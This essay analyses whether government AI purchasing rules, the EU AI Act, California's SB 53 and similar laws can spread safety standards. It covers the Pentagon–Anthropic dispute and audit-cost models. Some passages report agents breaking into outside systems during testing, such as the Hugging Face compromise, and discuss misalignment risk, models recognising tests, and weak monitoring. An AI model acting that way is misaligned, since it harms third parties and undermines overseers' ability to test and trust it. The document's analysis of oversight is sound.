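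In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits and let a 27 February deadline pass. That day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Supply-chain risk laws let the government exclude suppliers whose products an enemy could use for spying or sabotage. The government had previously aimed such measures at foreign companies.

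Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. In February it put its revenue at $14 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been only 1.4% of revenue, so M in the earlier model was very small. The designation threatened much more of its revenue, because Anthropic also sells to companies that work for the Pentagon. Hegseth first said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal notice was narrower and covered contractors' use of Claude in their defence work. Even so, the company told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

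The Pentagon argued that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. It said that federal law and the department's own policies already restricted surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that commanders could not stop to negotiate with a company during a crisis. It also feared that Anthropic might change or disable the model during an operation.

Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to choose targets on their own. It also thought the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can legally buy location records, browsing histories and other scattered data about Americans, and AI could assemble them into a detailed profile of almost anyone, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent mass surveillance. In court, Anthropic said that it could not access classified networks to alter or switch off Claude. It argued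 that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its public position, and was misusing a law meant to address sabotage.

In the contract dispute, the Pentagon had good reason to avoid a supplier that might withhold permission in an emergency, and the developer could reasonably decline work it considered dangerous. The designation is harder to justify, because the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying from someone else. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco made a similar point in March when she temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations.

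The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts. In August 2026 it won a ruling against one, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by 2 to 1. The government can therefore still treat an American developer as a supply-chain risk after a dispute about usage limits. Other developers may conclude that such limits are risky to put in a government contract, and this could most affect smaller companies that depend more on defence work.

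The legal battle was continuing in late October, but it had not stopped civilian agencies from buying Claude. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that on 27 October GSA announced a 40% discount for federal agencies, with no minimum purchase. GSA had taken Anthropic off its own AI platform in February. The previous deal had charged $1 per user, and Google was offering its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency. At those prices, developers can't be selling for the immediate revenue. They presumably hope that officials will come to depend on their products, or that other customers will take a government contract as a recommendation. These hopes give a government buyer some influence beyond what its spending would suggest.

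### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the February deadline. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its contract cites existing laws and Pentagon policies on both subjects, and OpenAI says the versions in force at signing will apply even if the laws or policies later change. OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters and arranged for employees with security clearances to follow the work. After criticism, the company amended the contract within days to say that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

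xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses. In April, press reports said that Google had accepted "any lawful government purpose" for classified work, with wording that discouraged the two disputed uses but gave Google no veto over the military's decisions.

OpenAI's terms may prevent some of what Anthropic feared, but mostly by repeating limits the government already placed on itself. If officials and OpenAI disagree about whether those limits allow a particular analysis of purchased data, the contract does not clearly favour OpenAI. Anthropic wanted a ban that did not depend on how the government interpreted the law.

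The Pentagon's demand shows that buyers can push standards down as well as up. When one supplier refused to remove its limits, others were willing to sell on looser terms. A standard that relies on developers' restraint is therefore weak against a determined buyer unless every developer refuses or the law stops them from accepting such demands.

Looser terms for the military need not make AI less safe for everyone else. Since 2025, Anthropic has offered a separate version, Claude Gov, which refuses less often when national security customers ask it to work with classified material. The ordinary Claude keeps its usual behaviour. Because a separate version costs AI companies so little to make, neither stricter nor looser government terms have to spread to other customers.

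### Europe's model clauses

European public buyers can use model contract clauses for AI that developed from terms the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published a draft for the whole EU in 2023 and revised it in March 2025 to match the final AI Act. The clauses are voluntary and not an official Commission position.

The full version is for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who receives public benefits. Throughout the contract, the supplier must look for and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also check its training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, protect the system against attack and help the buyer explain decisions to the people affected. The buyer can audit compliance. A lighter version covers other systems, and buyers can remove any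 terms that do not suit them. Price, liability and delivery dates belong in the rest of the contract.

If a Dutch city bought software to detect benefit fraud, these clauses would protect its residents much better than GSA's would. But they cover harm from the system the city buys and its intended use. They were not written to stop a stranger from misusing the underlying model or stealing its weights. They fit EU procurement law fairly easily because nearly every duty relates to the product in the contract.

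There seems to be no public count of the contracts that use the clauses. For high-risk systems, the clauses mostly repeat what the AI Act will require, so their main use may be to let buyers demand these protections before they are legally required. Small authorities may also find them hard to use, because a town with no AI specialist can copy the audit clause into its contract but would struggle to carry out an audit.

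### British guidance

Britain relies mainly on advice. The government published guidelines for AI procurement in 2020 and an *AI Playbook* for officials in February 2025. The playbook advises officials to involve procurement staff early, understand a system's limits and keep meaningful human control. It does not make contracts conditional on testing by the AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates frontier models, although the institute has some of the expertise that Tillipman found missing in American purchasing teams.

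Under a firmer British requirement, central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. The record describes how the tool works, who supplied it and what risks the department found. Suppliers have to give departments some of this information, so the requirement indirectly applies to them too.

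Departments were slow to comply. In March 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 records by that January. The National Audit Office had earlier reported that 37% of the public bodies it surveyed were already using AI. Some of those uses probably did not need a record, but the small number published still suggests that many departments treated a mandatory rule as optional. No supplier lost a sale over a customer's failure to publish a record.

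### American states and cities

California began asking suppliers about generative AI after a 2023 order by Governor Gavin Newsom. Bidders must disclose whether their product uses it and complete a fact sheet, and state officials assess the risk before they buy. In March 2026 Newsom ordered officials to propose new certifications for AI suppliers, covering safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. He also told the state to make its own judgment about companies that the federal government had labelled supply-chain risks, so California could keep buying from Anthropic even if the Pentagon would not.

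Most of California's planned certifications concern harm to users and citizens. They would do little about theft of model weights or about weapons, which California covers in a separate law on frontier developers. Connecticut also focuses on individuals, and since 2024 its agencies have had to assess, before using an AI system, whether it would cause unlawful discrimination. Several states banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Like GSA's limits on foreign control, those bans are based on a model's origin and do not set a safety test that an American competitor would also have to pass.

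San José reviews AI products before purchase and uses the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet. San Francisco requires its departments to publish an inventory of the AI they use. These measures put little burden on suppliers, who can reuse a completed fact sheet for other cities, much as federal suppliers reused their accessibility paperwork. The effect of these measures depends on whether officials reject products when suppliers' answers are poor.

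The contracts suggest that such terms are still unusual. Kim and Kesari found that most state AI contracts did not mention transparency, fairness or accountability. Their sample included contracts from California, which has some of the most detailed guidance in the country. The finding does not prove that officials ignored the rules, because some of those contracts may have been older than the guidance and a fact sheet can exist outside the contract. But a promise is harder to enforce if it is not in the contract.

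Governments also acquire many AI tools without a formal purchasing process. Researchers led by Nari Johnson at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities and found that departments often obtained AI through small purchases, free trials or updates to software they already had. A police department might buy a records system in 2022 and find in 2026 that the supplier has added a feature that drafts reports. The city's AI specialists may never see the product, because nobody has asked for bids. GSA's clause partly addresses this for federal agencies by covering AI in document tools and letting officials amend existing contracts. A city would need similar terms in its ordinary software contracts, including those that do not mention AI.

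## Access to the European and American AI markets

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that apply to developers of the most capable AI models, whoever their customers are. These laws cover dangers that purchasing rules mostly leave out, such as help with biological weapons. In 2022 researchers predicted that parts of the EU's AI Act would change products around the world. There is little direct evidence of that so far, but the requirements they thought most likely to spread do not apply until December 2027 or later.

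### What researchers expected

Siegmann and Anderljung worked from the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. The draft labelled AI systems "high-risk" if they were intended for sensitive uses such as hiring, and required those systems to meet new standards and go through conformity assessment. They estimated that high-risk systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They thought de facto spillover was especially likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers, certain legal technology and some systems that sort people by their physical features. They thought it was less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, because suppliers tend to serve one region.

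Their forecast depended heavily on the cost of separate versions. Some requirements affect choices that developers make early, possibly including what data to train on. A company that wanted a non-compliant version would have to split the product at that point, which they call "early forking", and then maintain two sets of software. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine is much easier to add for Europeans alone. Siegmann and Anderljung still saw a modest chance that companies would show the notice everywhere, because removing it for some customers might look dishonest.

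Another reason was that the EU would be among the first to spell out what trustworthy AI requires in practice, so other governments and companies might adopt its definitions before they had alternatives.

Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, expected a smaller effect in *The EU AI Act Will Have Global Impact, but a Limited Brussels Effect* (2022). Engler agreed that makers of regulated products such as medical devices would probably build to the EU's rules worldwide. For software that makes decisions about people, Engler thought the effect depended on how closely the system connected different countries. A jobs site that ranks candidates in every country with one system would be hard to divide. A hiring tool that a supplier adapts for each employer already comes in separate versions, so the supplier can leave the American versions unchanged.

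In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) worry that countries that copy the Act would also copy its weaknesses. They explain that the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act on its power over the single market and modelled it on product safety law, which treats a risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works for a machine that might crush someone's hand, but it is much harder to apply to a benefits system that treats thousands of applicants slightly unfairly. Suppliers also have to turn abstract requirements into software themselves, and they usually assess their own compliance.

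Their criticism is weaker when applied to frontier safety. Product safety law was designed to prevent harms such as deaths from a pathogen, although nobody can estimate very well how likely those deaths are.

| What the rules cover | Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast of de facto spillover | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Particularly likely | Duties start in August 2028 |
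| Some worker management, legal and biometric systems | Particularly likely | Duties start in December 2027 |
| Credit scoring and various government uses | Less likely | Duties start in December 2027 |
| Notices and labels for AI content | Modest chance | Duties began in August 2026, so it is too early to tell |
| General-purpose models | Possible, though the draft had no special rules for them | Enforceable since August 2026; earlier voluntary promises obscure any effect |

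### The rules for general-purpose models

Before the Act became law in 2024, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Illinois law. These duties began in August 2025.

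The voluntary code of practice has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has not signed, and the list includes none of the leading Chinese developers. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they have to prove it in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

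For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with $14 billion in annual revenue, Anthropic's figure in February, 3% would be $420 million. The office can also restrict a model's sale, as Borak (2026) reports in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, and its evaluators can ask for source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

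According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) says the requests went to more than 30 providers and focused on systemic risk, after several models had broken into outside systems during testing that summer. In one case, an agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

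Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but even with them the office would have to concentrate on a few companies.

The Hugging Face case also exposed a difficulty with market access rules, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. A developer's duties under the Act generally begin when it puts a model on the EU market, and the Act excludes models that companies use only for research before then. Huxiu's commentary treats this as a gap in the law, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover some models that companies never release to the public.

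### How the high-risk duties slipped

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but companies did not have the technical standards they needed to comply. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and EU governments gave it final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

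The adopted law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The first of the missing standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

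In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) says she thinks the EU mostly gave itself more time, and she calls the changes more cosmetic than real. The delay still weakens the argument from timing, because companies will spend at least 16 more months building hiring and medical products without having to meet the EU's rules, and some may now wait to see whether the new dates hold. The law that introduced the delay did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and it gave the AI Office wider powers.

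### Did the Act change anything elsewhere?

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks and reports on their models that anyone in the world can read. The practice is older than the EU's duties, so it did not start as a de facto spillover from them, although it resembles one. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Meta released one in February 2025, then refused to sign the EU's code a few months later.

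The code may have led companies to test their models more thoroughly or protect them better. But companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and have to publish summaries only when this helps to manage the risks. Outsiders therefore cannot easily compare what a company did before and after the code took effect.

The Act may contribute most by making existing promises harder to drop. A company can withdraw a voluntary framework whenever it likes, but the EU can now fine it for abandoning the parts that EU law requires. Customers outside the EU would benefit too, since they use the same weights. In the earlier model, W is close to zero for testing a model and protecting its weights. It may be higher for filters that block dangerous requests, since a developer can switch them off for some customers.

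Studies that look for mentions of the Act in company documents add little evidence that companies apply its rules outside Europe. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the Act were headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. Many of them presumably sell in Europe and have to comply there, so they could mention the Act without having changed anything for other customers.

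*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found "only faint traces" of the Act in developers' privacy documents, and only Mistral, a French company, cited it. However, developers are unlikely to describe tests for biological weapons in a privacy policy.

There are also signs of the lobbying that Vogel described. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluation of AI models and for an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) points out that much of this was already EU law, which Amodei did not mention. Anthropic would lose little if its competitors had to meet rules it already follows in Europe, but it was already calling for safety rules before the EU's took effect.

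### Late and missing releases

Companies can also respond to EU rules by releasing products there later or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 language models released by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. About 11% of them (roughly 41 models) reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% in Britain. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the GDPR accounted for most of the delays that regulation caused. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but their data end before the AI Office could impose fines.

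The wording of the law may matter less than how regulators apply it. Meta kept models that handle both images and text out of the EU but released them in Britain, which had kept the GDPR in its own law. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta objected to how long EU regulators took to interpret the rules. Meta still planned a separate, text-only version for Europe. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Google and Apple also held back AI products, and that many European policymakers suspected the companies of doing so to make a political point.

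Some delays had little to do with European rules. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the company's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). In June 2026 OpenAI limited the early release of a new model to the United States.

Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) also describes a case in which Anthropic could not make a separate version. The company shut off the affected models for everyone because it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals. An AI company can usually tell which country a customer is in but often does not know the customer's nationality. A rule that depends on something the company cannot check may therefore affect all its customers.

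### Foreign copies and American threats

Siegmann and Anderljung also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, especially those that trade heavily with the EU. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's law, it sets extra duties for AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, and it requires labels on some AI-generated content. But its largest fine, 30 million won (about $20,000), is negligible for a global developer, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year.

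The EU's risk categories have spread to some countries, but its penalties have spread much less. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with similar categories in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, and Vietnam adopted a risk-based law a year later. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Japan chose a law without fines.

The United States has pressed the EU to go easier on American technology companies and accused the Commission of forcing them to sign the code of practice. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump said that the EU was "robbing" American companies and would pay "a very big price". The fine was unrelated to AI safety, but the Commission may hesitate to fine OpenAI if it expects tariffs in return. The EU gave way to similar threats over its emissions charge on foreign flights. It has not yet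 given way on the duties for frontier models. It did delay the duties for high-risk systems, and the missing standards are enough to explain that delay, though American pressure may have made the decision easier.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Huxiu notes that later retraining counts towards the total. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report on each new model when they release it, and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.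 The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far less than the EU could fine a big developer.

New York's RAISE Act, which the state rewrote in March 2026 to follow California's law, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither state requires a developer to pass a safety test or get approval before releasing a model.

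SB 53 can influence AI abroad in a way that the EU's AI Act cannot, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. A developer could avoid the EU's Act by giving up its European sales, but to avoid California's law it would have to move its business and perhaps give up its Californian customers as well.

California can also ask about models that a developer keeps for its own use, which a rule based on sales has trouble covering. However, it has little hold over a developer in Beijing with no staff or business in the state, while a market access rule can apply to Chinese and American sellers alike. Few governments could copy California's approach, since very few have a leading developer within their borders.

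### Congress and the states

Congress could override these state laws, as it took away California's waivers for car emissions. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband funding from some states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the states can enforce their laws unless a court or Congress stops them.

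Three proposals now before Congress would go further than California. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, says that all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most resembles medicine licensing because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to judge a model against when deciding whether to block it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has the support of one Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the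 government limit how quickly capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

The effect abroad would depend on what "block" means. An order that stopped an American developer from releasing a model anywhere would also protect customers in other countries, even countries with no AI law. If the order covered only sales in the United States, the developer could launch in Europe or Asia first.

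### China's registration rule

China also restricts access to its market, mainly to control the content AI systems generate. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must register a generative AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the public. Before registering, the company must assess the service's security, which includes testing the model's answers to a long list of questions, many of them political. The rules do not cover services offered only abroad.

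Siegmann and Anderljung expected little de facto spillover from Chinese rules because many companies already made separate products for China, though they thought exports by Chinese companies might be an exception. DeepSeek's R1 model, which anyone could download from January 2025, avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings even when people ran it on their own computers outside China. Within a month, the American company Perplexity had retrained the model to answer them and published the new version.

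## Whether AI purchasing rules could set standards abroad

Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). In February the figure was $14 billion. Few governments spend enough on AI to matter much to a company of that size. But some safety measures cost a developer about the same however many customers it has. A fairly small contract could therefore pay for them, and customers in other countries would benefit too.

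### What government orders are worth to developers

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million for each developer. If the Pentagon spent that in a single year, it would equal 0.25% of Anthropic's current sales and 0.4% of OpenAI's, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts at about $50 billion a year. Both shares are smaller than GSA's 0.7% share of the American car market in the 1960s. A government would have to spend $810 million a year with Anthropic to account for 1% of the company's sales.

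These annual figures scale up a short period of recent sales, so they are higher than what the companies have earned. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, as Dina reports in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn* (2026), and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Even by these lower figures, the Pentagon is not an important customer.

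The US government can still cost a developer far more than the value of its orders. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, at least ten times the value of the contract. It warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or ask for extra contractual protection (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). But those losses would result from a blacklisting, and a developer that simply declined to bid under a new safety clause would probably lose little beyond the contract.

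Cloud companies could strengthen a purchasing rule. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to government agencies and also resell AI models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and become its main cloud and training partner. If agencies accepted only audited models from their cloud suppliers, Amazon would have its own reason to want Anthropic's models audited. However, the cloud companies already run separate data centres for government customers, so Amazon could offer the audited models there and leave its ordinary catalogue unchanged.

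### What a developer can change for one customer

AI developers already make several government versions of their products, including Anthropic's Claude Gov. OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, launched in January 2025, gives agencies much the same product that other customers use, but lets them run it inside their own Microsoft cloud accounts. In 2024, Microsoft set up a version of GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a network not connected to the internet. Grogan predicts that classified AI will permanently diverge from commercial AI, with different data and rules. These products are weak evidence for that prediction, because they seem to rely on the same expensive initial training as the commercial models.

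The cost of confining a rule to one customer depends on which part of the product the rule covers. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, is only text, so a developer can easily write a different one for each customer. Refusals are nearly as easy to vary. The developer can adjust the filters around the model for a single account, or spend rather more to retrain a copy of the model to refuse less.

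Training is much harder to duplicate. Grogan cites estimated training costs of $60–100 million for GPT-4 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5. If a government required a developer to leave papers on engineering viruses out of the training data, the developer would be unlikely to pay for a second training run to give private customers a model trained on them. Tests before release also examine a model that all customers will use, although a government version that behaves differently would need some tests of its own.

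If the clause covers only the government's copy of a model's weights, the developer can put that copy in an isolated data centre and protect the others no better than before. A thief could then steal another copy, which may be almost identical. To prevent this, the clause would have to cover the weights wherever the developer keeps them.

### Two clauses in numbers

Suppose a government is considering two clauses. One requires the supplier to disclose its system prompts to the agency. The other requires an outside auditor to check the supplier's pre-release testing of each new AI model. In the earlier model of a firm's choices, M is the profit at stake with the buyer, C is the cost of complying for that buyer, W is the net cost of extending compliance to all other customers, and S is the cost of a separate version.

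The amounts below are hypothetical and in millions of dollars a year. In this example, the supplier keeps 20% of the contract's value as profit before compliance costs.

| Clause | C | W | S | What a supplier that stays does | It leaves if the contract is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of system prompts | 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 | Discloses them to the agency only | 1.5 |
| Audit, with little delay | 10 | 2 | 300 | Has everyone's model audited | 60 |
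| Audit that delays a launch | 10 | 70 | 300 | Has everyone's model audited | 400 |
| Audit, with older models allowed | 10 | 2 | 1 | Keeps an old audited model for the agency | 55 |

Disclosing prompts to a purchasing agency doesn't lead to wider disclosure. The supplier can email them to the agency under a confidentiality agreement at little cost, while publishing them might help competitors and people looking for ways around the safeguards. Anthropic may see little disadvantage in publishing, since it has published the prompts for its consumer chatbot since 2024, but no purchasing rule led it to do so.

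The two middle rows assume that the agency must receive each new model, already audited, on the day of its general release. To avoid auditing the model it sells to everyone else, the supplier would have to train a second, equally capable model for the government, which is why S is 300. Having the shared model audited is cheaper. A Brazilian bank that rents this model would get the same tested weights as the agency, though it might get different filters and would have no right to read the audit.

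If the audit causes little delay, a government contract of only $60 million, or 0.07% of Anthropic's current sales, is enough to keep the supplier. The threshold is low because an audit costs roughly the same for a thousand customers as for a million, whereas a carmaker pays for another airbag with every car. A small developer that expects $5 million from the government would still leave.

Delay changes the result because it affects every customer. A month's sales at Anthropic's current rate are $6.75 billion. If a late launch costs the company profit equal to 1% of one month's sales, W rises by about $68 million, to $70 million. The supplier then needs a contract worth $400 million a year, twice the Pentagon's ceiling. A government that wants its audit clause to spread would therefore have to consider the auditor's speed as carefully as the fee.

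The last row shows the outcome if the agency accepts any audited model. The supplier keeps last year's audited model running for officials and sells the new, unaudited one to everyone else. American agencies had a similar problem with Windows NT, which received its security rating shortly before its replacement went on sale.

The cheap deals GSA has negotiated would not meet any of these thresholds. Google charges 47 cents per agency for Gemini. At that price M is near zero or negative, so a developer would accept an audit only for later or indirect benefits.

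### What an outside assessor can establish

An audit clause that spreads is useful only if auditors can judge whether a model is dangerous. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic made eight claims to support its view that misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. One was that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic also listed weaknesses in the argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

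METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

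The review shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's case, but it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in that position can judge whether a conclusion follows from the evidence but can't easily tell whether the developer left something out. Anthropic also had the right to block publication or remove passages, though it did neither.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on deeper access to information about how AI was speeding up the company's research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but added that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic had announced that it was starting to give a METR team much the same access as its own employees, but these reviewers had begun their work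 earlier and did not have it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors.

METR could publish that disagreement but little of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of what the assessors had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Better access therefore helped the assessors more than it helped anyone relying on their conclusions, including government buyers.

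If a contract required only "an independent review", Anthropic would have satisfied it with a report that its reviewers found inadequate. The buyer needs to specify how much access the auditor must have and what result is good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance that could help buyers specify access. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company provides. The second requires more private information and an examination of the whole company. The top two are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

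An audit clause might now be a small burden for Anthropic, and would change little at first, because the company already works with METR and other evaluators. The clause would matter more to a competitor with no outside evaluator, or to Anthropic if it later wanted to stop using them.

### Developers with nothing to lose

Brundage and colleagues point out that some frontier developers sell nothing to governments. They also mention Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize selling to outside customers. A purchasing rule gives such companies no reason to change, because M is zero.

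M may also be zero for a developer that lets anyone download its model's weights. A ministry using such a model could still pay an assessor to test its copy, which is an advantage over closed models. But the assessor could not see how the developer had trained the model or tested it before release. If the model failed, the ministry would choose another, and everyone else could still download it.

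Grogan thinks governments will favour open-weight models because no supplier can withdraw them or restrict their use. That would move public spending towards the developers that a purchasing rule influences least. But the argument depends partly on open models having caught up with the best closed ones, and they remain some months behind, so a government that wants the most capable model still has to deal with its developer.

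Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Brundage and colleagues say outside assessment is less common in China. American agencies can do little through their purchases to make it more common, because their restrictions on foreign AI already exclude most Chinese models. A Chinese developer would therefore gain no federal contracts by passing an American safety test.

### When the government changes

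A developer also has to consider how long a purchasing rule will last. President Biden's AI order lasted 15 months, and GSA can rescind its new clause. Suppose protecting its weights properly would cost a developer $30 million, and the contract that requires this earns $12 million a year. The developer would need two and a half years to recover the money. If an election is two years away and the opposition dislikes the clause, the developer might reasonably decide not to bid.

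Some improvements would probably outlast the rule. A developer that has built a secure data centre saves little by dismantling it. Audits, however, are a new expense for each model, so a developer could stop them with the next release unless private customers had come to expect them.

The next government could also use its purchases to demand weaker safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. A developer would find such a demand harder to accept if its contracts with other large customers already required stricter safeguards.

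### Between a law and doing nothing

Brundage and colleagues describe purchasing rules as a possible middle course between requiring audits of the whole industry and leaving it alone. Before buying AI for fields such as health or defence, a government would require an audit at a stated level of assurance by an accredited auditor. This would give auditing firms steady work and might help them hire and train people. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they have an interest in the proposal, but they say that even strong purchasing rules are unlikely to deal fully with the risks.

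Their preferred audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. That makes sense if a model can do harm before anyone buys it. But EU procurement law might limit a ministry to an audit of the model on offer.

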